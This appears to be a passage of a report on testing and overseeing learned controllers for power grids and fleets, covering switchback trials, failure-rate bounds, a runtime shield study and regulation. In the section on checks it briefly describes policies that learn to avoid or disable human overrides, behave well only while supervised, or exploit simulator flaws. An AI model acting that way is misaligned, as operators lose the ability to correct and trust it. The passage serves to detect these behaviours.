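When a policy first takes control, testing it on half of the customers and comparing the two halves can give misleading results if both halves draw on the same limited supply. Suppose that ten drivers are free and 20 passengers want a ride, ten under the new policy and ten under the old one. The new policy claims drivers faster, so seven of its passengers get a ride and only three of the others do. It looks more than twice as good, but if it had served all 20 passengers, ten would still have gone without a ride.

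A switchback trial avoids this by putting a whole region under one policy for a set period and then under the other. Lyft, DiDi and DoorDash have all run such trials. Drivers start each period wherever the previous policy sent them, so when periods are short, the previous policy still affects much of what is measured. Longer periods reduce this carryover but leave fewer comparisons, since four weeks contain 1,344 half-hours but only 28 days. Researchers can also discard data from the start of each period, as Luo and colleagues did in their cooling trials.

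Slow harms may not show up in a switchback trial. If low pay under the new policy makes some drivers quit, they are missing during the old policy's periods too, so the comparison shows no difference. The trial may also miss the harm from a rival who gradually learns to exploit the policy. Measuring these effects requires comparable regions that each stay under one policy for months.

### How long a clean record has to be

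For rare, severe failures, the main limit on any trial is its length. If a policy fails on any given day with probability $p$, and the days are independent, the chance of $n$ days without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

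An operator needs about 30,000 days without a failure, or 82 years, to show that a policy fails on fewer than one day in 10,000. If one failure occurs during the trial, the requirement rises to about 47,400 days, or 130 years.

Running the policy at 100 sites would shorten the 82 years to 300 days, but only if the sites fail independently. That might be nearly true of buildings in different cities, but not of substations in the same storm. Evidence about an old policy also may not apply to its retrained replacement. Alibaba, for example, retrains every six weeks, so a policy can run for at most 42 days without a failure, which is only enough to put the failure rate below about 7 per cent a day. A simulator can get through 30,000 days much faster, but the bound then applies only to failures in the simulator.

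No operator can wait 82 years, so the limits that matter most have to hold even when the policy is wrong. A separate check on the policy's actions also makes the testing manageable. Suppose that 300 days in shadow mode pass without a dangerous proposal, and that engineers then feed the check 300 dangerous actions and it blocks every one. Each result supports a bound of about 1 per cent. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, a dangerous action gets through on fewer than

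$$0.01 \times 0.01 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

of days, and the testing took less than a year. (The confidence is somewhat lower, at least 90 per cent, because both bounds have to be right.) Everything depends on the failures being unrelated. If the policy trained on the same model that the check uses, a single error in that model can cause a dangerous proposal and also hide the danger from the check.

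### A runtime shield on a simulated grid

A runtime shield is a separate check that blocks or replaces any policy action that would break a limit. Malik (2026) tested one on Grid2Op in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. Before each action, the shield simulates the next time step and vetoes the action if any line would exceed its limit. The paper describes the replacement inconsistently, as the safe action closest to the policy's choice in one place and as doing nothing in another.

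Malik trained the policies with PPO on the 14-substation grid, without building the shield's limits into the reward. A "flat" policy chose grid actions directly, while a hierarchical one chose broader goals for the grid's topology and left execution to a lower layer. In a stress test, Malik forced a line out of service in each of 20 episodes. Each episode lasted at most 200 five-minute turns, or just under 17 hours.

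| Controller | Average turns survived | Average peak line load, as a share of the limit | Average vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Flat policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the flat policy's survival, but the peak load still averaged 14 per cent above the limit. These figures contradict Malik's description of the limits as hard invariants that hold however bad the policy is. The load probably exceeded the limit because the forced outage overloaded other lines by itself. A shield can only choose among the available actions, so it cannot prevent an overload if every action, including doing nothing, leaves a line overloaded.

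The shield blocked about 15 per cent of the flat policy's decisions and about one in 800 of the hierarchical policy's, so most of the hierarchical policy's advantage probably came from how it chose its actions. The stress-test results don't include the hierarchical policy without the shield, or an agent that does nothing, so we can't tell from them how much the shield contributed to the best score.

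Malik also tested the policies, without retraining, on a larger grid with 59 lines. All four versions in that comparison lasted the full 200 turns, including the flat policy with no shield. That policy's peak load averaged 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the complete system, which averaged 12.4 vetoes per episode. Malik presents these results as evidence that the design carries over to unfamiliar grids, but the test was too easy to show whether the shield was needed, since every version lasted to the end.

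The test also gave the shield an advantage by letting it make predictions with Grid2Op's own model, which matched the grid it was protecting. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute, or cautious approximations. Suppose the shield allows predicted loads up to 98 per cent of the limit, but real loads are 5 per cent higher than predicted. It will then accept an action with a predicted load of 97 per cent, and the real load will be about 102 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 95 per cent solves this, but the shield will then block some harmless actions too.

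Looking only one turn ahead is risky because an action that is safe now may leave no good options an hour later. Malik suggests longer predictions as future work.

Even a shield with a perfect model does not check for harms that nobody has written down as limits. Cutting off a village's power lowers the load on the lines, so a shield that checked only line loads would allow it. It would also allow a policy to reduce the same power plant's output every day. In a delivery fleet, a shield that enforced only drivers' hours and van capacity would let a policy serve the same suburb last every evening.

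Operators can also learn from the number of vetoes. Malik treats frequent vetoes as a sign that the policy and the limits are badly matched, and a rising number could be an early warning of drift. Including that number in the reward would be risky, though. When Pronovost and colleagues rewarded their lunar lander for avoiding interventions, it learned to stay away from the ground.

### Checks for habits learned from games

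A policy may score well because it uses sacrificial tactics or exploits flaws, so a good score can't rule out either. Finding them takes tests designed for the purpose.

Engineers can test whether a policy treats the operator as an enemy by varying how helpful the simulated operator is. In the worked example with the overloaded line, holding a reserve is cheaper only if the operator helps less than 62.5 per cent of the time. A policy that can see the operator's past responses should therefore hold the reserve when the operator helps 30 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 47 instead of 73, and rely on the operator when that figure is 95 per cent. If it holds the reserve in both cases, it is planning for an enemy, or at least ignoring the evidence that it doesn't have one. Relying on the operator in both cases means taking help for granted, which may be worse. The Overcooked studies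 give good reason to vary the simulated operator in this way.

Sacrificial tactics are hard to find unless someone records the losses. For every parcel held back, plant turned down or customer disconnected, the log should include the size of the loss, who bore it and what else the policy could have done. CISA and ASD's ACSC already recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI systems, under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines. But an expert cited by Wilden (2026) in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did or why.

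With a log like this, some patterns are easy to test. Suppose two districts are equally suitable for disconnection, and the same one loses power all 20 times. If each choice were a coin toss, this would happen in about one of every 500,000 sets of 20 choices. There may be an innocent reason, such as a slightly cheaper feeder, but a person then has to decide whether it is good enough. Totals can hide such patterns, as DiDi's tests of its reduced policies suggest.

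To test how a policy responds to overrides, developers need two sets of training runs, one with a simulated person who sometimes intervenes and one without. If policies from the first set avoid situations where the person intervenes, or disable the means of intervening, training has taught them to resist control. Orseau and Armstrong's results suggest that this depends partly on the algorithm, so a team that changes its algorithm should repeat the test.

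A policy may also behave well only while supervised, as one of Langlois and Everitt's learners did. Engineers can test for this by comparing the policy's behaviour with and without a supervisor. The comparison is informative only if the policy gets the same clues about supervision as it would in use, such as a signal that an operator has logged in.

The staff need testing too. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and to plan how to bypass a failed AI system. A grid drill should start from a state that the policy created, preferably halfway through a switching sequence, because staff would have to take over from such a state. Starting from the usual layout would make the drill too easy.

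To find simulator flaws that a policy exploits, engineers can run the policy in a second simulator, written by a different team, and first check the episodes where the two rewards differ most. They can then change one suspicious rule at a time to see whether the score depended on it. Random disturbances are a weak way to search for such flaws, and a learned attacker like Pan and colleagues' is a better one. The two agencies' list also includes regular red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.

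Regulators should compare the profit of a bidder in an electricity market with everyone else's bill, because both rise in inc-dec gaming, whereas a company that earns more by generating power more cheaply doesn't raise the bill. A regulator with a good market model could rerun each day in simulation with the company bidding at cost, and investigate when the company's actual profit and the total bill are both higher than in the simulation. This check would also detect ordinary market power, which a regulator would want to know about anyway.

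### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act applies its main technical and management requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. According to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*, these systems include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heat or electricity. The requirements cover risk management, automatic logging, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight with a way to stop the system.

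These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

Some learned controllers may never fall under these duties. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's account of draft European Commission guidelines, describes the high-risk category for infrastructure as narrow. A system must be intended as a safety component and meet other conditions. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, an analysis for energy companies, points out that the possible consequences of a system's failure can make it a safety component. By that test, a policy that switches power lines would probably qualify, but a program that bids in an electricity market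 or assigns parcels to vans probably would not, although either could impose losses on people who have no say in its use.

The Act also requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights, including which groups it is likely to harm. It exempts critical infrastructure from this duty. A grid company could therefore meet the Act's technical requirements without examining whether its policy keeps disconnecting the same district.

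The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary but more specific about control. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them, and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They mention reinforcement learning when they define machine learning, but their detailed example is a program that predicts generator failures so that staff can plan maintenance. Their section on testing covers how realistic the test equipment is and when to move to production, but not what a controller's reward leaves out or how a policy learns to respond to people who interrupt it.

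In May 2026, NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued a voluntary guideline on large new consumers of electricity, including data centres. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports that NERC had seen such customers cut their demand or make it swing within seconds, too fast for control-room staff to respond. The guideline deals at most with AI's demand for power, not with AI as a controller. But such fast swings give operators a reason to want more automatic control, so the lack of guidance on learned controllers may soon matter more.

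On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days and disclose their policies for it (Utility Dive, *AI in the Power Sector*). The commission will judge those policies against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. Its list of risks includes invented answers, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", the closest match to a learned policy failing outside its simulator. Utilities must also report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). In October, Connecticut's attorney general asked that state's regulator to review its utilities' use of AI (Roman, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026).

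New York's definition of AI covers decisions that influence real environments, so a learned controller would belong on the list. The uses reported so far are mostly forecasting, inspection and customer service. The two categories of model do little to identify riskier uses, because a program that predicts tomorrow's demand and a policy that switches power lines would both count as classical machine learning. The commission could distinguish them in the next round of reports by asking what each system can change without a person's approval and what reward its developers trained it to maximise.
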